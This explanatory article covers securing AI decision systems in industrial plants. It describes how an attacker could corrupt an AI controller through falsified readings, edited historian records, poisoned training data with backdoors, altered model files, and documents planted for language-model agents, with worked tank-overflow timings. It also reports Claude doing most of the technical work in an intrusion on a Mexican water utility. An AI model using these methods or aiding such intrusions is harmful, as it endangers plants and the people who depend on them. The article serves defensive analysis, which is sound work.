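# Securing AI decision systems in industrial control and operational technology

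## What AI decides in an industrial plant

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. It runs power stations, refineries, waterworks, railways and factories, as well as the heating and door locks of most modern office buildings. Its main part is the industrial control system, which consists of the sensors, controllers and networks that run an industrial process. For most of its history, OT followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. Some plants now add AI components, meaning learned models, optimisers or language-model agents whose output influences a physical process. Many of these only advise a person. Others change the settings of ordinary controllers or move valves themselves, so a wrong output from them makes equipment move wrongly, whether the cause is an attacker or a broken sensor.

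### From sensor to valve

Most industrial control works as a loop. Suppose a pump feeds a water tank through a valve, and the plant needs the water to stay 3 metres deep. A sensor measures the level. According to IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?*, a transmitter then filters and amplifies the raw signal and converts it to a standard form. The signal goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors in real time.

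The PLC compares the reading with its setpoint, the target value it has to hold, and calculates a correction. It usually does this with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which bases the correction on how large the error is now, how much error has built up over time, and how fast the error is changing. The PLC sends the result to the valve's actuator, which moves the valve and changes the level. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. Cycle times in industrial loops range from milliseconds to minutes, according to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute.

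A supervisory system above the PLCs collects their readings, displays them to operators, raises alarms and sends the PLCs new setpoints. On a single site, such as a refinery, this is usually a distributed control system (DCS). Pipelines and power grids, where the equipment may be hundreds of kilometres apart, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). A database called the historian stores past readings and commands, which makes it an obvious source of training data for AI.

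The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, separate from the control system's, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. On the tank, it might cut power to the pump when the level reaches a certain height, regardless of the PLC's command. Engineers traditionally kept it physically disconnected from the control system so that a control failure could not disable the protection. NIST notes that some newer designs let the two systems communicate. This gives operators more information, but it also creates a path from the control system to the safety system that physical separation ruled out.

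### Where the AI sits

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels from 0 (the machinery) to 5 (the company's business network). The table is based on December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, and partner agencies.

| Level | Equipment | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps, motors | Usually none; the devices supply data for models elsewhere |
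| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process or line | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows; joint analysis of plant and office data |

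Predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3, while language models mostly work at Levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. A level shows where software sits and, through the zones and conduits that security engineers draw around equipment, roughly what it can connect to, but it is a poor guide to how much the software can do. A program on a Level 3 server that writes setpoints can move a valve at Level 0 about as surely as the PLC can.

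AI components in a plant can be classified by what they compute or by what they are allowed to do with the result. The first classification gives roughly four kinds, including predictors and optimisers. A predictor estimates something, such as the chance that a bearing will fail this month, and changes nothing until a person or another program acts on the estimate. An optimiser uses a model of how the process responds to search for the settings that score best on an objective. Advanced process control (APC), long established in refineries and chemical plants, works this way and sends setpoints to PID loops.

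Engineers train a learned controller before putting it into operation, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. In operation, the controller maps the current readings directly to an action. A language-model agent takes a text instruction, plans some steps and calls other software to carry them out. Developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same request can produce different answers, which is a drawback in a control room.

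The other measure is the mode of authority. In advisory mode, the AI recommends and a person decides. In supervisory mode, it changes setpoints, and ordinary controllers act on them. In autonomous mode, it controls the equipment directly. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) draws nearly the same distinctions among its own products. On the tank, an advisory system might suggest a level of 2.5 metres, which the operator can type in or ignore. A supervisory system enters the 2.5 metres itself, but the PID loop still moves the valve. An autonomous system sets the valve opening, with no PID loop in between. Engineers can move a model from one mode to another without changing its calculations, so a model that was harmless in advisory mode may deserve another review once it controls the valve.

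### The column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented case of autonomous mode is a distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant passed from the chemical company JSR to ENEOS Materials in April 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam, and a change in the weather could upset the balance. Neither PID nor APC had managed to maintain it. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), operators were adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

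The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa built a simulation of the column, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) learned in that simulation. Engineers compared the resulting controller's behaviour with past operating records and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For the next six months, operators reviewed the proposed valve settings and typed in the ones they accepted. The companies connected the AI to the valves only after this review.

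The AI system ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for most of a year, through swings of about 40°C in outdoor temperature. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system, which had cut steam use by 40 per cent. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, and the plant's production technology manager, Yoshiro Sakura, reported no model-related problems.

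The 40 per cent figure comes from the longer test, although a 2026 trend report from the trade fair ACHEMA attributes it to the 35-day test. It is a comparison with manual control, so it can't be used to estimate what a learned controller would save on a column that PID or APC already runs well. Sakura's team deliberately left such loops alone.

Yokogawa's accounts of how well the model coped with changes to the plant may conflict. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa reported that the same control model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, which is based on interviews with the plant's staff, describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. These may have been different shutdowns. If they were the same, the evidence for robustness is weaker than the announcement suggests, because engineers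 had replaced the model.

For security, the safeguards around the AI matter at least as much as the savings. According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Rule-based limits constrained its outputs. The existing alarms stayed on, as did the interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators could stop the AI at any time and return to normal DCS operation.

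Staff also recalled that during the 35 days nervous operators phoned to ask whether they could switch the AI off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The movements turned out to be good, but an operator who sees an unfamiliar valve movement cannot quickly tell whether the decision behind it is inventive or corrupted, and the trial was not designed to test this distinction. Yokogawa and Control Global describe only disturbances from weather and changes in feedstock, and neither mentions a test with falsified sensor readings.

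### How common this is

Yokkaichi is no longer the only example. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal, the step that strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In the first results, use of steam and amine, the stripping solvent, fell by 10 to 15 per cent and electricity use fell by about 5 per cent. A detailed evaluation was still under way. ACHEMA also cites a Covestro polyester line at Dormagen in Germany, which has run autonomously since June 2024, and the fertiliser plant SOCAR Carbamide.

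It is harder to tell how far the practice has spread beyond such showcases, because surveys count different things. In the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Survey* (2026), 76 per cent of manufacturers reported using vision systems and 66 per cent machine learning, mostly with no indication of what the models may control. Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026* (2026), which surveyed more than 140 manufacturers, found that 42 per cent used machine learning, 40 per cent generative or agentic AI, and 18 per cent "Physical AI / closed-loop systems". The last category probably includes robots as well as process control, so 18 per cent seems to be the upper limit for closed-loop process control among those respondents. Only about one use case in five had spread consistently across sites.

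Process industries such as chemicals and metals seem to be more cautious. IoT Analytics (2026) surveyed 120 senior people in these industries and found APC in place at 78 per cent of companies, while 38 per cent were exploring AI optimisation and 29 per cent AI assistants. Deployment of AI remained low. APC software has been choosing setpoints at most of these companies for some time, so closed-loop AI is already common if APC counts as AI, but in use and still uncommon if only learned controllers count.

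Self-assessments of autonomy also disagree. ACHEMA reports that most participants at a November 2025 conference of NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, placed themselves at Level 2 of a five-level autonomy scale. *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* in Chemical Processing reports a Schneider Electric poll in which 400 energy and chemicals executives gave their companies an average of 3.52 out of 5 on a similar scale. On the poll's scale, a plant at Level 3 corrects defined deviations within programmed limits, and a plant at Level 4 makes certain decisions itself and then reports them. The lower rating fits the deployment figures better and comes from people closer to the equipment.

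*From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, proposes a much larger role for AI, as the core of the control system. In this design, a language-model agent reads a description of the task, writes the control program, tests it in simulation, installs it, and rewrites it when requirements change. Ordinary deterministic code, which gives the same output for the same input, would drive the actuators moment by moment instead of the AI.

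This is a proposal backed by a small demonstration. The agent wrote and installed a program for a sorting line on a hobbyist-grade computer, with three coloured lights standing in for the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm. It then adapted the program to handle several types of product. It completed both tasks without human help after the initial prompt, though that prompt already described the control logic in words and included the wiring details. Liu and colleagues argue that deterministic code keeps operation safe and predictable. It does seem predictable, but it isn't necessarily safe, because a deterministic program with a mistake in it repeats the mistake on every cycle. They list correctness and timing among the unsolved problems, and suggest mathematical verification of the generated code.

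### Why a plant is not an office

A control system that rewrites its own programs would also conflict with how plants manage change. Office IT staff can usually install an update overnight and reboot. Many industrial processes run continuously, and NIST advises operators to plan outages days or weeks ahead. The vendor and the plant both have to test an update first, and the system may need revalidation afterwards. Some controllers run operating systems that no longer receive security patches.

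The age of plant equipment makes AI systems harder to secure. NIST puts the life of office IT components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. IoT Analytics gives a range of 20 to 50 years for the specialised assets of process plants. An AI model that engineers retrain every few months may therefore depend on a controller that is decades older and has too little memory to run encryption.

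Control commands also have deadlines. A valve command that arrives two seconds late may be wrong because the process has moved on, so any security check between the AI and the valve has to fit inside the loop's cycle time. Locking an account after three wrong passwords, a sensible access control in an office, could be dangerous on an operator's console during an alarm.

These differences reflect different purposes. Office security mainly protects information, while the first concern in a plant is safety, which means keeping people, equipment and surroundings from physical harm. The part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly is called functional safety. Security deals with people who interfere on purpose. The two overlap, since an intruder who disables a shutdown system has created a safety problem, but they call for different reasoning. A second pump protects well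 against breakdown because two pumps rarely fail by chance in the same hour, but an intruder who can stop one may well be able to stop both. NIST warns that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. Security can also interfere with safety, as with the locked console, and NIST considers a security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

### The tank in numbers

As a worked example, suppose the water tank has a floor area of 10 m² and a level limit of 4.5 m. Users downstream draw between 0 and 0.02 m³ of water per second. An AI component sets the inflow between 0 and 0.06 m³ per second to save pumping energy. It has room to optimise because the tank stores water, so inflow need not match outflow from one minute to the next.

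The level changes at a rate equal to the difference between the flows divided by the floor area:

rate of rise = (inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area

With the inflow at its maximum and nobody drawing water, the level rises at 0.06 ÷ 10 = 0.006 m/s, or 6 mm per second. An empty tank would reach the limit in 750 seconds, and a tank filled to 3 m would reach it in 250 seconds, a little over four minutes. Heavy demand downstream only slows the rise to 4 mm per second, because the pump can deliver three times what the users can take.

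The plant also has a simpler, trusted fallback controller that takes over when operators or a protective check withdraw the AI. It needs 60 seconds to shut the inflow, and water keeps entering the tank meanwhile.

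## How an AI decision can be corrupted

An inflow of 0.06 m³ per second is an ordinary command for the tank's pump, and the PLC carries it out whether the tank is empty or nearly full. An attacker can therefore cause a flood without breaking into the PLC, by making the AI component choose full inflow at the wrong moment. That choice depends on sensor readings, stored records, training data, the model file and, for a language-model agent, whatever text it reads. In advisory mode, it also depends on what the operator sees. An attacker can interfere with any of these, and ordinary faults can corrupt most of them too.

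### False readings and false records

To falsify a live reading, an attacker needs access to the sensor or to a device or network link between it and the AI. The AI's calculation stays the same, but it uses the wrong tank level. Suppose the AI fills the tank to 4 m overnight, when electricity is cheap, and the level reading is 0.6 m too low. The real level would reach 4.6 m, which is over the 4.5 m limit. A working safety instrumented system has its own level sensor and would stop the pump first, so staff would see an unexplained shutdown instead of a flood. If the reading is 0.6 m too high, the tank holds less water than the AI's plan assumes. Users downstream may run short, and no high-level trip would alert staff.

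This problem isn't specific to AI. A PID loop with the same false reading would also hold the wrong level, so moving the AI from autonomous to supervisory mode doesn't help if the AI and the loop rely on the same sensor. Unlike a PID loop, many AI components also use a lot of other data. Some draw on the historian, which sits at Level 3, closer to the office network than the sensors are. An attacker who can edit the historian can change such an AI's output without touching anything at Levels 0 to 2.

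Suppose the tank's AI forecasts demand from the historian and fixes the inflow for 15 minutes at a time. An attacker changes the records to show the maximum demand, 0.02 m³ per second, at hours when users draw nothing. The AI sets the inflow to match. The level then rises at 0.02 ÷ 10 = 0.002 m/s, and a tank that starts at 3 m reaches the limit after 750 seconds, two and a half minutes before the plan ends. The live readings are correct throughout. If the AI updated its plan from the level sensor every minute, the level would rise only 12 cm before the first correction, so this kind of attack works best against systems that plan far ahead.

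### Poisoned training data and altered models

An attacker who cannot access the running plant may still be able to access the model's training data. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes how false examples in that data can create a backdoor, which changes the model's output only when a particular condition occurs. The model can pass its validation tests if the test data never include that condition. On the tank, the AI might run correctly for months and then choose full inflow the first time a rare combination of level, demand and temperature occurs.

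An attacker can also falsify data in the historian, such as last night's demand. The harm to the forecast ends when somebody corrects the record, but if engineers have already trained a model on the false data, the model remains corrupted after the correction.

Altering a finished model is more direct. The attacker needs write access to the server that holds the model file or to a supplier's update system. A learned model is mostly a long list of numbers, and an engineer can't tell a malicious value from a good one by reading them. The surrounding program, its inputs and its screens stay the same, but the altered model can output any command the AI has authority to issue. Operators also expect a new version to behave somewhat differently, so they may not suspect a malicious update.

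A compromised supplier can affect many plants at once, because even plants that share no pipes or cables may share a model, a software library or an update channel. Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode exposure. They add that tools for listing everything an AI system depends on are still immature, so a plant may not know what it shares with others. They found 65 sources on these and related routes of attack, but that count measures how much people have written about such attacks and is weak evidence of how often they happen to plants.

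### Text that an agent reads

A language-model agent receives its instructions and its reference material as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions into a document the agent will read, such as a manual, an incident ticket or a supplier's notice. The attacker may be able to change that document without access to the plant's network.

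Text can corrupt an agent's decision without containing an instruction. Suppose a maintenance note falsely states that a tank's level sensor now reads half a metre too high. An agent that takes the note into account would raise its recommended setpoint by half a metre, which would be sensible if the note were true. A filter that looks for hidden commands would find none. In advisory mode, an operator may catch the bad recommendation, but in supervisory mode the tank fills half a metre higher than intended.

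Staff sometimes adopt AI tools without a security review, for instance to troubleshoot a fault or write code. Thapa and colleagues call these tools shadow AI and worry mainly about plant data leaking to outside companies. But an engineer who follows a public chatbot's advice on a valve also brings AI into the plant's decisions, and the plant has no record of it.

### The operator's screen

When a person makes the final decision, an attacker can falsify the operator's display instead of tampering with the AI. This requires access to the operator's workstation or the server that supplies it with data. The attacker can change either the recommendation or the plant values the operator would use to judge it. If the display shows a level of 2 m, advice to raise the inflow looks reasonable whatever the real level is. People also tend to accept plausible advice from a machine.

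Intruders have already falsified operator displays. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, a group that US agencies believe is affiliated with Iran has attacked PLCs in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March 2026, and the FBI found manipulated data on operators' screens. The group also connected to the PLCs, so the attacks were not limited to the displays.

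### Faults that look like attacks

The same wrong decisions can occur without an attack. A sensor may fail and keep reporting its last value. Data may also be stale, meaning correct but late. With full inflow and no demand, the tank rises 6 mm per second, so a reading two minutes old is 0.72 m too low, a larger error than the falsified reading in the earlier example. Drift is a change in the plant or its data after training that makes a model less accurate. It usually works more slowly, as when a pump wears or a new housing estate changes the pattern of demand.

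| What staff see on the tank | Innocent cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Level reading is consistently too low | Sensor out of calibration | Altered signal |
| Level reading stops changing | Failed sensor or transmitter | Old values replayed in place of new ones |
| Demand forecast is wrong at certain hours | Stale records or a new user | Edited historian |
| Decisions worsen after an update | Badly chosen training data | Poisoned data or an altered model file |
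| Agent cites a wrong fact about the plant | Outdated manual | Planted document |

The AI component cannot distinguish a faulty reading from a falsified one using a single input, because the two values may be identical. Comparing several inputs helps, since independent faults rarely occur at the same moment. However, an attacker can falsify several readings so that they agree, and engineers normally take agreement as a sign that sensors are working.

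In the first few minutes, it hardly matters whether a sensor has failed or an intruder is altering its signal, because the operator should withdraw the AI either way. The difference matters a good deal for the repair, since a new sensor won't stop an intruder from altering the signal further along the network.

### Harm through wrong answers alone

The best-documented sabotage of this type did not involve AI. Symantec's *Fast16* analyses malware whose oldest components appear to date from around 2005. The malware targeted LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two programs that engineers use to simulate car crashes, explosions and the behaviour of materials. It changed the programs' instructions as the computer read them from disk, so that the programs produced false values, but it did not tamper with any machinery.

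It did this selectively. Its main methods took effect only in simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material reached a density that uranium attains when an imploding nuclear weapon compresses it. Two of its three methods introduced the error gradually, which avoided a sudden jump in the results. An infected copy would still have given the right answer in a car-crash simulation, much as a model with a backdoor can pass validation.

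Fast16 also spread from computer to computer within the target's network. OffSeq's *fast16*, a summary of the original research, explains that this made the wrong results consistent across a facility. An engineer who repeated a calculation on a second infected machine would have got the same false answer, so comparing the two results would not have revealed the error.

It is unclear how well the sabotage worked. Help Net Security reports that engineers got distorted results with no sign that anything was wrong. Symantec is more cautious, and its argument seems stronger. The malware changed only some values, so they would have been inconsistent with other values that depended on them, and an expert might have noticed. The malware could also handle up to ten versions of the software, and its developers added support for one older version after a newer one, perhaps because suspicious users had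 gone back to it. This is inferred from the malware's code, and no testimony from users confirms it.

The origin of Fast16 is also unconfirmed. In *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that a state was almost certainly responsible, probably the United States, and that Iran was the target. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports only that researchers at the security company SentinelOne, who discovered the malware, found evidence that the United States may have developed it.

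Engineers train some plant controllers in simulations, as Yokogawa did for the Yokkaichi column. If the simulation were corrupted, the controller would learn to run a plant that behaves differently from the real one, and testing it in the same simulation would not reveal the error. Yokkaichi's operators spent six months reviewing each proposed valve setting against the real column, which would have given them a better chance of finding such an error.

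### AI in the attackers' hands

In the 2025 and 2026 incidents that involve AI, by contrast, the attackers used AI against ordinary equipment. The security company Waterfall counted just 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Help Net Security attributes the rarity of such attacks to a shortage of process knowledge, which AI might help attackers overcome. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder destroyed refrigeration compressors by setting valves so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded them. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a programming error, and its developers had never finished the code meant to change the chlorine and flow.

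In an attack on the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, AI supplied some of the knowledge the intruder lacked. The utility was one of several Mexican government organisations that the unknown intruder broke into between December 2025 and February 2026. The OT security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the utility intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work once the intruder was inside the office network. Claude identified a server connecting the office and industrial sides and rated it a valuable target, although the intruder had shown no earlier interest in OT. Claude then ran an automated password attack on the server, which failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder ever got into the OT network.

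The intruder also used OpenAI's models, mainly to process stolen data. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that it had banned the accounts involved and that the intrusion itself relied on other companies' models (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*). This is consistent with Dragos' account of which models the intruder used for which tasks.

Dragos concludes that the models contributed no new techniques against OT, but that they cut the work of building tools from days or weeks to hours and made OT easier to find for an intruder in the office network. That seems fair for Monterrey, where decent passwords were enough to stop the attack. It is less reassuring about future attacks, because models have improved since. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in December 2026 two OpenAI models took over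 the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, there were no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (19 August 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn of attackers who use AI-generated scripts directly against controllers. The scripts pass as legitimate monitoring tools and can read and change a PLC's memory and programs. The attackers look for PLCs that are reachable from the internet and have known flaws or weak passwords. The targeted models include safety controllers, on which a safety instrumented system may depend.

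The agencies think the activity is probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and they do not name the attackers. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, who runs the OT testing company Frenos, says that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". He adds that many owners don't know their PLCs are exposed, because an outside contractor set up the connection.

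### The attacks on US water systems

A few weeks before that advisory, intruders attacked water systems across the United States. Minnesota was the first state to report attacks, with at least 30 incidents on 26 and 27 July, and Greig puts the total at dozens of utilities in at least 12 states. CISA later counted more than 100 targeted systems in July, according to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026), and often found PLCs connected directly to cellular modems. Operators probably lost control of fewer systems than that. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* reports that the attackers locked some small-town operators in the Midwest out of their control systems.

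Responsibility for the attacks remains disputed. On 22 July, before the Minnesota incidents, federal agencies had warned that Iran-affiliated hackers were exploiting PLCs from Siemens and two other manufacturers. By 31 July investigators were examining a possible Iranian role, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). President Trump said the same day that he did not believe Iran was involved, and blamed Minnesota. The Straits Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* reported in August that cybersecurity experts suspected Iran but federal officials had not formally accused it. However, *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026), by the think-tank analyst Carter Musheno, treats the attacks as Iranian.

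In November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that Iranian government hackers and pro-Iran criminals had targeted US networks since the war with Iran began in February, and had increasingly turned to water and several other sectors. His testimony, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*, describes a general pattern and does not establish who carried out the July attacks. NDTV was still calling the Iranian link suspected that month. Iran is the leading suspect, but the public evidence does not prove that it was responsible.

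It is also unclear whether AI played any part in the July incidents. Greig suggests that the August advisory extends the same campaign to other industries, but the agencies did not attribute the July incidents to the people behind the AI-generated scripts.

### No confirmed attack on a plant's own AI

In all of these incidents, the attackers targeted PLCs, displays, office networks or simulation software. None is a confirmed attack on a plant's own AI component. The security company Kaspersky compiled a roundup of roughly forty industrial incidents from the second quarter of 2026. Help Net Security's account of the roundup describes only some of them and mentions no attack on a plant's own AI component.

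A lack of reported attacks is fairly weak evidence that plant AI is safe. Few plants let a learned model control anything yet, so attackers have had few targets. A successful attack might also go unrecognised. If a tank overflowed after a corrupted decision, staff could easily blame a bad sensor or model drift, replace the sensor or retrain the model, and report nothing.

### How one failure spreads

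So far this account has gone through the inputs one at a time, and Thapa and colleagues argue that this misses something. Lists of attack types, assets or stages in a system's life sort the pieces of an incident, they say, without explaining how a local error becomes a failure of the whole system. Their framework has five dimensions instead:

- capability emergence, meaning what AI newly allows attackers and defenders to do
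- infiltration pathways, through data, models and suppliers
- cross-system propagation, where a failure passes from one system to others
- control authority, or who actually determines the outcome during an incident
- response capacity, the organisation's ability to detect, contain and recover.

In an invented power-grid scenario, a transmission operator uses a supplier's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise on operations. The assistant consults manuals, tickets and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, or a model update. During a busy period, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. A tired employee with little time accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. The action doesn't necessarily break any component, but it may change protection settings or assumptions about power flows and so put more strain on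 neighbouring systems. Other software then reuses the same false information, which delays the diagnosis.

An analyst using a list of attack types would classify this incident as prompt injection, data poisoning, supply-chain compromise or operator deception, depending on which part they examined. Each label would be accurate for that part, but none would explain why a false document at one company strained a neighboring grid.

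The argument is persuasive about what lists leave out, but the evidence is thinnest for the framework's main addition, the spread of failures between systems. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues kept, 157 concern new capabilities and only 23 concern this spread. They acknowledge the gap and attribute it to the difficulty of observing how failures spread. A plant still needs lists, because it can't trace where a false document went unless it knows which systems read that document.

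The framework leads to a useful measure, the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment. Researchers more often report detection accuracy, but an accurate alarm is of little use if nobody can act on it in time. At full inflow with no demand, the tank takes 250 seconds to rise from 3 m to its limit, and the fallback controller needs 60 seconds to shut the inflow. That leaves 190 seconds for a person or an automated system to notice the problem, check that the alarm is genuine and decide to withdraw the AI.

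## Protecting networks, data and model files

An operator needs those 190 seconds only after a wrong command has reached the pump. Asset-based protection tries to prevent wrong commands by guarding everything the AI component depends on. Engineers list the assets, rank them by how much harm each could do if corrupted, group them into zones and restrict traffic between the zones. The method is older than industrial AI, and most of it still applies. The main difficulty is that an AI component has more dependencies than a PLC, and some are far from the plant.

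### Listing and ranking the assets

Many organisations don't have an inventory of their networked OT. US civilian agencies had until September 2024 to complete one. Two years later, the Government Accountability Office found that only seven of the 22 agencies it reviewed had fully met the requirement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*.

An inventory for AI has to list the devices the plant owns and also record who can write to what. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In 26 per cent of operational AI deployments, the AI could write data or commands back to control systems. In another 26 per cent, respondents didn't know whether it could. These systems typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host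 and an automation vendor's equipment, and no single party documents what the combination can do.

For the tank, suppose the AI component sets the inflow itself. The inference server in the table is the computer that runs the model.

| Asset | Worst result if an attacker corrupts it | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | The AI overfills the tank or lets it run low | High |
| Inference server | Any inflow at any moment | High |
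| Model file | Any inflow at any moment, until somebody replaces the file | High |
| Update channel | A bad model, perhaps at several plants at once | High |
| Historian | A wrong demand forecast, for up to 15 minutes at a time | Medium |
| Training data | A hidden fault in the next model | Medium |
| Operator screen | The operator doesn't notice the tank overfilling | Medium |

The ranking uses consequence alone because there are too few known attacks on plant AI to estimate how likely each type is. Some ranks are debatable. Training data is only "medium" because engineers may catch the fault before the model goes into service, but a backdoor can pass validation. The ranks also depend on the mode of authority. In advisory mode, the operator screen would move to the top because the person reading it makes the decision. Staff therefore need to repeat the ranking whenever they give the AI more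 authority.

### Intel's eight asset types

A list of assets based on a tour of the plant will miss those that exist only where developers build and test the model. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel (2025), sorts the assets of any AI system into eight types. The paper is about AI in general, so the tank examples here are not from it.

| Asset type | On the tank |
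|---|---|
| Inputs | Level reading, recent demand, electricity price |
| Outputs | The inflow command |
| Output details or explanations | The forecast and confidence figure shown to the operator |
| Dataset | Historian records used for training and validation |
| Model parameters | The numbers in the model file |
| Hyperparameters | Settings chosen before training, such as the model's size and the scaling of readings |
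| Validation or monitoring criteria | The tests a new model has to pass |
| Validation or monitoring results | Test reports and records of drift |

It is easy to forget to protect validation criteria and results. An attacker who lowers a pass mark can get a bad model approved without changing the model, and one who steals the test reports learns where the model is weak. The paper's five examples of validation criteria are little help because they repeat its five examples of inputs, apparently by mistake.

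Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue mainly that an analyst should start from a system's weaknesses rather than from known attacks. For each weakness, the analyst records which asset it exposes and what it would let an attacker do to that asset, then looks up which attacks this makes possible. When somebody publishes a new attack, the analyst can check it against this record. Existing frameworks such as MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, instead lead the analyst to take a known attack and ask whether each of its steps would work on a particular system. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that the analyst then needs visibility into every place where people built or ran the AI, and has to examine the system again for each new attack.

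To make the record precise, the paper distinguishes nine things an attacker might be able to do. Four are degrees of reading an asset, four are degrees of writing to it, and the ninth is withholding it. The most distinctive is "contribute", which means adding data to an asset without being able to read it. For example, an attacker who plants a false maintenance note adds text to the language-model agent's prompt without ever seeing it.

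These abilities usually weaken as they pass from one asset to the next. In the earlier tank example, an attacker with full control of the demand records had only limited control of the AI's inputs, because the level reading was still correct, and only indirect influence on the inflow. That influence was still enough to bring the tank to its limit in 750 seconds. The paper grades what an attacker can do to data, and its case study is an office system that retrieves documents for a language model. A plant also needs to rank these abilities by physical consequence, since even a weak one can do a lot of damage if it affects a pump.

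The approach seems most useful for components the plant buys. When engineers can't inspect a supplier's model, they write down their assumptions about it and the reasons for them, so that somebody can challenge them later. The approach also leads to two simple restrictions. A training program never needs to write to its source data, and a running controller never needs to write to its own model file unless it keeps learning in service, so the plant can remove both permissions.

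### Zones, conduits and security levels

Under ISA/IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for industrial security, engineers group assets with the same security needs into zones. Controlled connections between zones, called conduits, carry only explicitly allowed traffic.

The tank might have five zones. The safety instrumented system and its level sensor form the first, and the AI has no conduit to it. The control zone holds the other level sensor, the PLC and the operator screen. The inference server and its model file have their own zone, so staff can cut the AI off without losing the PLC or the screen. The historian belongs to the site-wide zone, and training happens in a zone outside OT. New models arrive through a buffer network between the plant and everything outside it.

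Conduit rules can be as specific as read and write permissions for individual data points inside a PLC, which CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, recommends. The tank's AI could then read the level and write the inflow, but it couldn't change the PLC's program or alarm limits.

The strength of these protections depends on the zone's security level. The standard has four, which describe the attacker that the zone should withstand:

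- Level 1: accidental or casual misuse.
- Level 2: a deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation.
- Level 3: a sophisticated attack with moderate resources and motivation, by people who know industrial systems.
- Level 4: a sophisticated attack by people with the same knowledge, extensive resources and high motivation.

Security levels do not specify a failure rate, unlike the similarly numbered safety integrity levels (SIL), which limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously.

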